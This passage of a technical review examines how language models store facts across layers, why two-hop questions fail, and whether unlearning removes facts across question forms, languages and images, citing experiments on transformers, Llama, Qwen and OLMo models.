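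Writing out the intermediate step removes this constraint. Once the model writes the word "France", that word enters the bottom layer as a new token, so the early copy is enough.

The argument does not require two copies of every fact. A model could link landmarks to countries in early layers and countries to capitals in later ones. A direct question about France could use the later link too, because the vector for "France" passes through all the layers. To answer "Which river runs through the capital of France?", the model must first find the capital, so a third link, from capitals to rivers, would have to come later still. But no fixed order works for relations that can combine in either order, as in "Bob's boss's friend" and "Bob's friend's boss". A model that answers both kinds of question in one pass needs some facts in two places, unless it memorises the answers.

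### Counting the bits

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, used relations of this kind to estimate how many copies a model stores. Suppose there are $N$ people, and each of $R$ relations links every person to another person chosen at random. Identifying one person takes $\log_2 N$ bits. Leaving aside the names themselves, the storage needed is

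$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{one store:}\quad & NR\log_2 N\\
\text{two copies in different layers:}\quad & 2NR\log_2 N\\
\text{a table of all two-step answers:}\quad & NR^2\log_2 N
\end{aligned}
$$

With 1,000 people and 10 relations, these come to about 100,000, 200,000 and 1,000,000 bits. Earlier research found that well-trained transformers can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the three schemes would need roughly 50,000, 100,000 and 500,000 parameters, so the size a model needs to learn the data is a clue to which scheme it uses.

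Johnston and colleagues trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on invented profiles of 1,000 to 250,000 people. They used each model's errors to calculate how much it must have stored under each scheme. The two-copy scheme fitted the 2-bit limit best. When models wrote out the intermediate step, the results were closer to those expected from a single store.

Johnston and colleagues do not consider this conclusive, because the calculation tests the storage scheme and the 2-bit limit together. In their single-step runs, models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter. If that is the true limit for these models, the total of nearly 2 bits from counting two copies of each fact is too high, and partial duplication might fit better than two complete copies.

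Some small models, trained on profiles with four relations instead of 17, matched the table of answers. In that dataset, memorising a two-step answer reduced the total training loss more than learning a single fact. The models apparently filled their capacity with these answers, and they could not answer any held-out two-step questions.

The other models' performance on held-out questions is more direct evidence. Training had presented every fact in a direct question, which should have been enough if each fact had a single reusable store. But a model could combine two facts in a new question only if it had already seen each one in the same position in other two-step questions. The layer-order argument predicts difficulty mainly with the second step, because an early store for direct questions should also serve the first, yet these models failed in both positions. Probes for the intermediate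 person did not help to explain this, because they did little better in models that seemed to use two copies than in models that seemed to memorise answers.

### Facts that the upper layers never learned to look up

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, did find the predicted difference between the steps. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 facts linking abstract symbols. The training data included every fact on its own, but 5 per cent of the facts were left out of the two-step questions. After long training, the model answered over 80 per cent of new questions that used a withheld fact as the first step, but almost none that used one as the second. It is unclear why the first step worked here and not for Johnston and colleagues, whose data and training differed in several ways.

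On direct questions, the answer had formed by layer 5 and the layers above mostly turned it into an output, so blocking attention to the subject in layers 6 to 8 had little effect. On two-step questions, blocking attention to the intermediate entity in the same layers reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The upper layers have to perform the second lookup, which training on direct questions does not require them to learn.

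Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they trained the upper layers on the withheld facts, presented as internal vectors instead of tokens. This in effect wrote a second copy of the facts, and it substantially improved accuracy on questions whose second step was a withheld fact. Second, they made the top four layers share the weights of the bottom four, so that the model ran the same layers twice. Models with shared weights correctly answered 74 to 97 per cent of these questions, across two architectures and both symbolic and natural-language data.

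The second remedy suggests that one copy is enough if the model can access it again. But sharing weights also made the intermediate entity's vector much more similar to that of an entity named in the prompt, so the improvement may have come partly from giving the second step an input it could use.

### Changing only the early or the late layers

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, tested where a larger model, the 32-layer OLMo-7B, stores facts for each step. They fine-tuned it on 20 invented facts at a time. In one dataset, the model needed the new fact for the first step. It learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo, then had to say which language people in his city speak. In the other, it needed the new fact for the second step. It learned that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, then had to name the mayor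 of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple.

They either froze some layers during training or trained all the layers and then reset some to their original weights. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among 20 possible answers, where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 9.5.

| Layers changed back or kept unchanged | Residence: direct | Residence as first step | Mayor: direct | Mayor as second step |
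|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24, frozen during training | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8, frozen during training | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| First 24, reset after training | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last 8, reset after training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
| Every layer (no fine-tuning) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The experiments with frozen layers show where a model can store a fact. Storing the facts in either the early or the late layers was enough for perfect direct recall, but the first step of a two-step question worked only with the early layers, and the second only with the late ones. The experiments with reset layers show where ordinary training had stored the facts. Resetting the last eight layers barely affected direct recall of the mayors but made the second step fail, while resetting the first 24 left the second step almost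 unchanged. The model had therefore stored usable information about the mayors in both ranges, and the second step depended on the late one.

This is good evidence for position-specific storage of newly learned facts, but weaker evidence about facts from original training, which a model meets far more often and in more varied contexts. The ranks may also overstate how well the model would do if it had to write the answer. The ability to combine new facts with old ones depended on the learning rate and was less reliable in the three other models that Feng and colleagues examined.

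A model may also be able to use copies in different layers to answer the same direct question. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* reports that a model can retrieve some fine-tuned facts either while processing the subject's name or at the last position, and that sometimes either pathway is enough alone. In those cases the copies are interchangeable for direct questions, even if the model can use only one of them for a particular step of a multi-step question.

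### Why the right order was not enough

*Hopping Too Late* (2024) gave earlier evidence that models often identify the intermediate entity too late. It introduced back-patching, which takes a vector from a later layer, inserts it in an earlier one and lets the model continue from there. This corrected the model's answers to some two-step questions. The earlier layers could evidently use the intermediate entity in a way that the later layers could not, as the layer-order argument predicts.

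If order were the only obstacle, though, placing the two facts in the right layers should solve the problem. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tried this with Llama 3 8B Instruct in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They taught the model invented facts such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model recalled the separate facts and combined them when it wrote out its reasoning, but it performed at chance without written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues point out that if the model stored each fact once in a random layer, about half the pairs would be in the right order, so it should answer about half the questions correctly.

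They then trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24. Next, they trained all the layers on example two-step questions and repeated the whole sequence once. The loss on new two-step questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

This result counts against order as a complete explanation, but the experiment tested only one arrangement. Training in stages also damaged recall of the separate facts. The second facts went into the middle of the 32 layers, whereas Feng and colleagues found that the second step in OLMo-7B depended on the last eight. Repeating the experiment with the second facts in those layers would be a fairer test.

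Models did better when only one fact was new. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama invented first facts, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, then asked for real information about the language. Without written reasoning, the model correctly answered roughly 20 per cent of these two-step questions, though it knew about 65 per cent of the second facts. It may have done better because its original training had already created copies of the real facts in later layers. But Feng and colleagues found that invented facts about mayors also worked as the second step, so a lack of such copies after fine-tuning cannot explain every failure.

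Balesni and colleagues suggest another cause. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the model to output "Hay", but the next step uses Hay as the input to a lookup. The vector that produces the output may not work as that input.

### When the next step cannot read the first answer

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) develops this into a rival explanation, in which the second step works but fine-tuning writes the intermediate entity in a form that this step does not read. Shi fine-tuned three models on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship of Japan. He then asked two-step questions that also required something the models already knew about the new entity, such as Japan's head of state. The models recalled the new facts 97 to 100 per cent of the time, but answered only 30 per cent of 213 two-step questions correctly. With their original facts, they had answered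 51 to 54 per cent.

The models often gave the intermediate entity as the answer, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state. In Qwen2.5-7B, Shi compared the vector at the description of the country with the vectors the model produces for the names of the old and new countries. At layer 24, the vector was closer to the new country's than to the old country's in 23 per cent of questions before fine-tuning and in only 38 per cent after.

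Shi then tested whether a better vector would repair the second step. He took the original model's vector for the new country from a sentence such as "This is about Japan" and inserted it where the two-step question described the country. On questions phrased as statements to complete, accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B rose from between 21 and 28 per cent, depending on the editing method, to 54 or 55 per cent. It reached 35 to 45 per cent in Llama-3-8B and 45 to 51 per cent in Qwen3-8B. Inserting the vector for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20 per cent.

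In a separate test on unedited models, inserting the right entity in early to middle layers raised accuracy from 3–6 per cent to 20–26 per cent. Naming the entity in the prompt gave only 22–34 per cent, so the insertion recovered much of the possible accuracy. Inserting it in late layers did not work, which fits the view that the second step needs enough remaining layers.

These results show that the models still had the second fact and could use it when they received a suitable vector, but not that the later layers looked it up. The inserted vector for "Japan" may already contain the head of state, because the early layers add a country's attributes at its name.

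The same problem affects Shi's remedy, which trains the vector for "the country of citizenship of" a person to match the original model's vector for the new country. This raised accuracy on the 213 questions to between 62 and 71 per cent, higher than the models had achieved with their own facts. But matching the whole vector could copy Japan's attributes along with its identity. A useful control would take the vector for Japan from a run in which the early MLP updates at its name were switched off. If the second step still worked, it would be more likely that the later layers had performed the lookup.

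Shi also reports a comparison that supports the layer-order argument. AlphaEdit changes how early MLP layers respond to the subject's name. The model answered 30 to 58 per cent of two-step questions correctly when AlphaEdit had changed the first fact, but 6 to 12 per cent when it had changed only the second. Shi's method, which trains all the layers, reached 73 to 94 per cent when only the second fact had changed. An edit in the early layers evidently has little effect when the model reaches the subject through another fact rather than by name.

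The two explanations therefore cover partly different failures. Shi's main experiments change the first fact and rely on an old second fact, while Zhang and colleagues' model fails when it has never been trained to use a particular fact as the second step. A model could need both a second copy of a fact in later layers and a first step that produces a vector those layers can use.

### What survives unlearning in one range of layers

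None of these studies tested unlearned facts with two-step questions. The closest result is from Feng and colleagues, who removed what training had added to one range of layers and found that the other range still supported some uses of the fact. But they did this by resetting weights, whereas unlearning requires finding a change that makes the trained question fail.

Suppose a developer trains only the early lookup layers to forget that Paris is the capital of France. The model could still answer the direct question from a late copy, as it did for most of the invented mayors, so the developer would have to train further. That training might change the vector for the name "France" until the late copy no longer responds to it. But in the question about Mont-Saint-Michel, the model identifies France from the landmark instead of the name, so it might still produce "Paris".

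If the developer trains only late layers, the model may stop answering both the direct question and the one about Mont-Saint-Michel. But a copy of the fact in an early layer could still let it answer "Which river runs through the capital of France?", because it can use Paris as an intermediate step without writing the word. A test that searches only for "Paris" would miss this leak.

Copies of a fact in different layers serve different steps in a chain of reasoning. An open question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and a multiple-choice item can all name France and require only one step, recalling its capital, so the layer-order argument gives no reason for each form to have its own copy. Leakage between those forms needs a different explanation, and a leak through a two-step question is not evidence for the copies that Elhelo and colleagues propose.

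Such a leak would not even show that a late copy survived. The model might have memorised a direct association between Mont-Saint-Michel and Paris, or the unlearning might take effect only when the name "France" appears, just as the name in the indirect questions about *Challenger* triggered RMU. Failure on the two-step question would also be ambiguous, since models often cannot combine two facts they know. The test should therefore use only two-step questions that the model answered correctly before unlearning, and should prevent the model from writing out the intermediate step.

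A direct test would be to train two versions of the model to forget the same capitals, using the same direct questions but changing the early layers in one and the late layers in the other. Each version would then be tested on recalling each capital directly, as the first step of a two-step question, and as the second step. If training the early layers left second-step recall intact, and training the late layers left first-step recall intact, that would support position-specific copies. Asking which language is spoken where Mont-Saint-Michel stands would check that the model can still get from the landmark to France, and two-step questions about countries whose capitals it should have kept would measure general damage to two-step recall.

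## Languages and images as ways of asking for the same fact

Translating a question keeps its subject and relation but changes almost every token of the prompt, whereas a two-step question changes how the model reaches the subject. "When was Stephen King born?" and its Hindi translation have the same answer but share no words, and Hindi usually writes even the name in another script. If unlearning in English also removes the answer in Hindi, it is unlikely to have worked only by making certain English words less probable. Places and professions make better test answers than years, because many languages write King's birth year, 1947, with the same digits.

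Translation also tests a different kind of copy. Elhelo and colleagues tie copies to operations such as recalling an answer or judging a statement, and a translated open question still requires recall. Their version of the copies account therefore does not predict leaks between languages, which would need a copy for each language or some other explanation. The single neurons that respond to the name of Paris in several languages suggest that at least some routes converge early.

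How the model learned the facts also complicates the question. If researchers teach an invented fact in five languages before unlearning it in one, the teaching itself may have created five copies.

### Unlearning in one language and testing in others

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, translated TOFU's questions about invented authors into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese. They also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters. They then made models forget a tenth of the authors in one language and tested the models in the others.

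Their measure of forgetting is a p-value. For each question, TOFU computes the ratio of the probability the model gives wrong answers to the probability it gives the right one. A statistical test then checks whether these ratios differ from those of a model never trained on the forgotten authors. A p-value above 0.1 counts as a pass, since the test has found no significant difference between the two models. The table gives the results for Llama 3 with UNLEARN, a method that subtracts part of the model's weights.

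| Unlearned in | English | Spanish | Italian | Hindi | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | **0.257** | **0.197** | **0.249** | 0.040 | **0.174** |
| Hindi | 0.002 | <0.001 | <0.001 | **0.154** | 0.090 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | **0.112** | 0.072 | 0.052 | **0.153** | **0.187** |

*P-values by language of the test. Bold marks a pass.*

Unlearning in English passed in every version except Hindi in its usual script, while unlearning in Hindi in that script passed only in Hindi. Lizzo and Heck suggest that English has more influence because the models saw more of it in training. Script also mattered, since unlearning in English passed on Hindi written in Latin letters, and unlearning in Hindi written that way passed in English.

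The effect of script could come from the authors' names. When a Hindi question is in Latin letters, the author's name probably has much the same tokens as in an English question. If the model looks up facts at the name, these two questions would share a lookup that a question in Hindi script reaches by a different path. Script would then affect how the model accesses the fact, and the model would not need a second copy of it.

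The p-values are also hard to interpret as a measure of forgetting. A model fails the test if it still remembers the authors, or if unlearning has damaged it so much that it no longer behaves like an ordinary model. Gradient ascent reduced Llama 3's general performance to zero, yet its p-value in English was as bad as before any unlearning. With UNLEARN, training in Hindi reduced the model's general performance in English by 31 per cent, and training in English reduced it by the same share in Hindi. The failures between those two languages could therefore reflect damage as well as surviving facts.

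Lizzo and Heck conclude that most unlearning methods fail to remove facts outside the training language. But on Llama 3, none of the six other methods passed even when both training and testing were in English. These methods' failures in Spanish are weak evidence about whether forgetting transfers between languages, because they had not worked in English either.

Lizzo and Heck also unlearned in all the languages but one and tested the one left out. In Llama 4, the p-value for Spanish rose from 0.218 after unlearning in the best other single language to 0.423 after unlearning in all the others. This gain counts against fully separate copies for each language, though the extra languages also meant more training data. But in Aya 23, a model built for many languages, the p-value for Spanish was 0.165 after unlearning in all the others, compared with 0.248 after unlearning in English alone.

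### Removing the part that languages share

An intervention on the weights gives more direct evidence. UNLEARN first trains a small matrix $T$ for each layer to perform a task, here answering questions about the authors to be forgotten. It trains one layer at a time and keeps the others fixed. Because the matrix has low rank, it can change the layer's output in only a few directions, which together span a subspace.

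The method then removes from $T$ whatever it has in common with related tasks. If $v$ is one of the directions for the target task and $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are directions for a related task, the new direction is

$$v' = v - \sum_j \frac{v\cdot w_j}{w_j\cdot w_j}\,w_j$$

This subtracts the part of $v$ that points along each $w_j$. With $T'$ for the matrix rebuilt from the new directions, UNLEARN changes the layer's weights to

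$$W' = W - \alpha T' - (1-\alpha)T$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far the method spares what the tasks share.

Lizzo and Heck found a subspace for each language in this way and split it into a part shared by all the languages and a part specific to that language. When they removed the shared part, the model passed the forgetting test in every language and kept most of its general performance. When they removed the part specific to one language, the model forgot in that language and lost a modest amount of performance there, but the other languages were almost unaffected.

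The mixed account predicts this. Recall did not survive the removal of the common part, though it should have if each language had a complete copy in its own remainder. Removing one remainder affected only Hindi, so the languages do not share the whole route.

The remainder might not store any part of the facts, however. UNLEARN trains its matrices to produce answers in a given language, so they will contain whatever helps with that, including the wording of Hindi replies. Removing the Hindi remainder might damage how the model expresses facts about these authors in Hindi while leaving the facts intact. The common part could hold the facts, or it could hold the authors' identities, which the model uses to reach separate copies of the facts. UNLEARN also trains its matrices from random starting values, so it finds directions that can produce the answers, which may not be the ones the model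 already used.

Removing a random subspace of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from merely disturbing the weights. Testing the Hindi remainder on Hindi questions about the retained authors would show whether it is specific to the forgotten facts. Lizzo and Heck also offer a t-SNE plot as evidence that the languages overlap, but t-SNE distorts distances when it reduces many dimensions to two, so the plot is a poor guide to how much the languages share.

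Their later paper, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, reports the same intervention from the same experiments, so it isn't an independent confirmation. Its analysis rests mainly on UNLEARN, and it does not claim that the size of the effects holds for other methods. It rules out bad translation as the main cause, since bilingual reviewers checked 400 examples in each version and approved between 93 and 99 per cent.

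Neither paper states which languages the models first learned about the invented authors in. A remark that models without real command of Spanish "overfit to the information learned in unknown languages" suggests that Lizzo and Heck taught the facts in each language they tested. If so, what remained after unlearning might result from that teaching.

### Facts taught in only one language

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* avoids this problem in its main experiments. Qwen2.5-7B first learned about all of TOFU's authors in a single language. It was then trained to forget two of them, in the same language or another, using DPO, which rewards refusals. The model was questioned in five languages: English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Another model judged whether each reply meant the same as the right answer, and agreed with human judges on 89 per cent of a sample.

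A model taught in Turkish scored 99 per cent on Turkish questions about the two authors but only 11 per cent on English ones. Training it to refuse the English questions lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. The model had never learned these facts in English, so there was no English copy to remove, and the training must have changed something the model also uses to answer the Turkish questions.

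That something could be the stored fact or the model's response to the author's name. English and Turkish share an alphabet, so a refusal triggered by the name would carry over between them no matter where the model stores the facts. The results partly fit this second explanation. Unlearning in German, which also uses Latin letters, lowered the Turkish score by 29 points, but unlearning in Chinese or Russian, which use other scripts, still lowered it by 17 and 16. When the model had learned the authors in Chinese, unlearning in any other language did not change its Chinese score.

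Refusals don't fully explain the patterns, because the study found similar ones with gradient ascent and NPO, which do not train the model to refuse. General damage doesn't explain them well either, since scores on the retained authors barely changed.

### Retrieving a fact and expressing it

A model that learns facts in English and then gets only 11 per cent of German questions right may be failing to retrieve the fact from the German question, or it may retrieve the fact and fail to put it into German. To tell these apart, the study asked questions in German and told the model to answer in English. This instruction contains no information about the author, so any improvement must come from facts the model could already retrieve from the German question.

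Scores on German questions rose by 61 points, closing about three-quarters of the 82-point gap with English, where the score was 93 per cent. That share of the gap therefore came from expressing the answer. For Chinese questions, the gain was 29 points out of a 79-point gap, so failures of retrieval could account for much more of it. Gains were smaller for facts taught in Chinese, at 10 to 12 points for every other language.

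This matters for unlearning because a model that scores low in a language may still be able to retrieve the fact when asked in that language. In the Turkish example, scores on the English questions rose 33 points when the model could answer in Turkish. The model was already retrieving the Turkish facts from the English questions, which helps explain how training on those questions could affect those facts.

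Across the 20 pairs of languages, those with larger gains also tended to have larger losses in the taught language after unlearning in the other language. The Pearson correlation was 0.50, so the gains account for about a quarter of the variation in transfer. The study infers that unlearning spreads further between languages with a stronger hidden connection. A shared alphabet could also explain some of the correlation, by making it easier both to reach the author from the name and for a refusal to carry over.

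In the study's internal measurements before and after unlearning, the model's states for the same question stayed similar through the early and middle layers and diverged only near the output. But the states for unrelated questions were also very similar, and the study warns that similarity doesn't show that the model retrieves the same fact.

Its experiment with shifted states is more informative about languages. The researchers computed the shift from English questions about other authors, so it contained no forgotten facts. Applying it recovered over half of the lost performance in English and part of it in the other languages, especially Chinese. Unlearning had evidently blocked access to the facts in a similar way in several languages. As with retraining, the recovery shows that the facts survived but not how many copies there were.

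### Does teaching in several languages create copies?

The same study also taught some models about the authors in three languages at once, which makes possible a comparison that the study does not make. If teaching a fact in both English and Turkish leaves two copies, unlearning it in English should reduce recall in Turkish less than it does in a model that learned the fact only in Turkish, because the unlearning would mainly affect the English copy.

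| Unlearned in → tested in | Taught only in the tested language | Taught in both and a third |
|---|---|---|
| English → Turkish | 55 | 49, 53 |
| English → German | 41 | 47, 49 |
| English → Russian | 10 | 4, 10 |
| English → Chinese | 0 | 9, 10 |
| Turkish → English | 16 | 42, 43 |
| German → English | 17 | 38, 47 |
| Russian → English | 13 | 9, 14 |
| Chinese → English | 7 | 10, 15 |

*Points lost in the tested language. The last column gives two models that differ in the third language taught.*

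There is no sign of such protection. Unlearning in English did about as much harm to Turkish and German whether or not the model had learned the facts in both languages, and unlearning in Turkish or German did far more harm to English when it had. The increase may arise simply because a model that hardly ever gives the answer in Turkish has little for the training to suppress, so unlearning in Turkish changes it less. The figures also vary with the choice of authors, by 14 to 18 points either way in several cells. Even so, the results make it harder to attribute leaks between languages to copies created when the model was taught the facts.

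Unlearning in two of the three taught languages also lowered the score in the third more than unlearning in just one did. In the model taught in English, Chinese and Russian, the English score fell by 10 points after unlearning in Chinese, by 9 after Russian and by 37 after both. This favours the explanation that the languages share part of the stored fact, although unlearning in two languages also involves training on more examples, which may have contributed to the larger drop.

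*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) suggests why teaching in several languages might lead a model to store a fact once instead of separately for each language. In a controlled setting, it traced failures to transfer facts between languages to separate representations that formed very early in training. The separation depended on roughly how much a text's language reveals about which facts the text contains, and on how easily the model could identify the language from the text.

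When every fact appears in every language, knowing the language doesn't help predict the fact, so training does little to separate the languages within the model. A distinctive script makes a language easy to identify, which would favour separation and fits the weak transfer to and from Chinese and Russian. This is only an analogy for TOFU, because models learn about its fictitious authors after they have already formed representations of each language. For facts learned in original training, it suggests that whether languages share a representation may vary by fact. A novelist discussed all over the world might have one shared representation, while a local politician who appears only in Turkish newspapers might have one that is hard to access from other languages.

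### Forgetting that spreads too far

With stronger training, the problem can be the reverse. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct facts about events after its release, in all ten languages of their benchmark. They paired each fact to be unlearned with a similar fact about a neighbouring topic, such as another hurricane from the same season. They then applied six unlearning methods to the target facts in one language at a time. The table shows the overlap between the model's replies and the correct answers, averaged over the languages used for unlearning.

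| Model | Targets, trained language | Targets, other languages | Neighbours, trained language | Neighbours, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Never taught the targets | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gradient difference | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

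Shao and colleagues describe the transfer between languages as incomplete because scores on the targets stayed higher in the other languages. But all these average scores are below that of a model that never learned the targets. Using that model's score as the guessing level gives a carry-over of 0.97 for SimNPO. On its face, this strongly supports a shared store, in models that had ample opportunity to form ten copies.

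The results for neighbouring facts weaken that interpretation. After SimNPO, these facts were intact in the trained language, but in the other languages their scores fell by 0.33 from 0.76, while the targets' scores fell by 0.60. More than half of the apparent transfer may therefore be general damage. The unlearning included retained facts only in the trained language, so nothing in the training protected them in the others. Accuracy on a reading test in all ten languages also fell from 81 to 61 per cent.

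The averages also hide large differences within a language pair, depending on which language was used for training. After unlearning with gradient difference in Bengali, the English score on the targets was still 0.519, but after the same training in English, the Bengali score was 0.009. Hindi and English show a similar asymmetry. One possible explanation is that training in English disturbs parts of the model that many languages use, but the benchmark does not measure where the model changed.

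In a second setting, Shao and colleagues tried to make the model forget a fact in one language and keep it in the others. All six methods failed, and the best score on the target facts in the other languages was 0.18, down from 0.81 before unlearning. If the model had a complete copy of each fact for each language, this should have been easy. But the failure is only weak evidence against such copies, because the methods also damaged neighbouring facts in those other languages.

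The contrast with *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* shows that how far forgetting spreads depends on the training and is not fixed by how a model stores facts. In that study, unlearning in English lowered Chinese scores by only 9 or 10 points, even in models taught in both languages. The study removed two authors at a time, showed the model ten retained examples for each example to be forgotten, and used a learning rate between a half and a tenth of those that Shao and colleagues tried.

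The two studies found opposite effects from changing the language of the answer, but they tested it under different conditions. Shao and colleagues found that forcing a different answer language after unlearning lowered the average score on the targets from 0.066 to 0.024, and scores on the neighbouring facts fell too. Their model had learned every fact in every language, so switching gave it no better way to express the answer and added a translation to the task. The gains in the other study came from models that had not yet undergone unlearning and could switch back to the one language in which they had learned the facts.

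### A name or a picture

A picture changes the query more than a translation does, because it removes the name. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, tested picture queries with UNLINK-VL, a benchmark for models that take images as well as text. One question is where Taylor Swift was born. Its counterpart shows her picture and replaces her name with "the person in the image". The answer to both is West Reading.

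The benchmark has 250 people, places and other subjects that the models recognised from both name and image before unlearning. Liu and colleagues used one picture of each subject for unlearning and another for testing. The models learned the facts in their original training, so we cannot tell how many languages or which pictures they learned them from. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B when unlearning could change all its parameters.

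| Method | Text → text | Text → image | Image → image | Image → text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 30 / 19 | 8 / 17 | 30 / 19 | 18 / 17 |
| DPO | 26 / 11 | 7 / 8 | 27 / 10 | 17 / 9 |
| NPO | 35 / 15 | 12 / 12 | 37 / 15 | 22 / 13 |
| Rejection tuning | 32 / 12 | 10 / 9 | 34 / 11 | 21 / 10 |

*Percentage points of accuracy lost, on target facts / on retained facts.*

With the guessing level set to zero, carry-over was 0.27 to 0.34 from text to images and 0.58 to 0.61 from images to text. Liu and colleagues emphasise this asymmetry, which also appeared in a larger model. It is sharper when the targets are compared with the retained facts. After training on text, performance on image questions fell about as much for the targets as for other subjects, or less, so there is almost no evidence that forgetting the targets in text carried over to images. After training on images, three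 of the four methods lowered performance on text questions roughly twice as much for the targets as for the retained facts.

Suppressing the answer words can't explain the difference between the directions, because both kinds of question have the same answers. Two other explanations remain, and they apply differently to each direction.

When unlearning with text does not carry over to images, the model still gives the birthplace of a person shown in a picture. It must have recognised the person, so the cause cannot be a failure to recognise them. The model might have a separate copy of the fact that image questions use. Or the training might have blocked the path from the written name and left the fact intact, much as RMU did with the name "Challenger".

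A second copy is plausible here because an image question, like a two-step question, requires the model to identify the person before it can recall the birthplace. By the layer-order argument, the model may then need a copy of the fact in later layers, which text training would miss if it mostly changed the early lookup. This is a hypothesis, since Liu and colleagues did not examine layers.

When unlearning with images does not carry over to text, the reason may be that the model has stopped recognising the person. A model may refuse to give the birthplace of the person in a picture because it has lost the fact or because it no longer recognises the person. In the second case, the fact is intact and the written name still retrieves it. With NPO, scores fell by 37 points on image questions and 22 on text questions. Some of the difference could come from pictures that the model no longer recognised,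 which the earlier screening could not detect because it took place before unlearning.

Asking the unlearned model who is in the picture would help separate the cases. If it can no longer name Taylor Swift, the leak through her name is not evidence of a second copy. If it names her correctly and answers the written question about her birthplace, but still fails the same question with her picture, then the problem is not recognition, and the model has either lost a copy that image questions use or learned an exception for answering them. The tester should ask for the name in a separate conversation, because if the model writes the name before answering, that could bring the birthplace back in either case.
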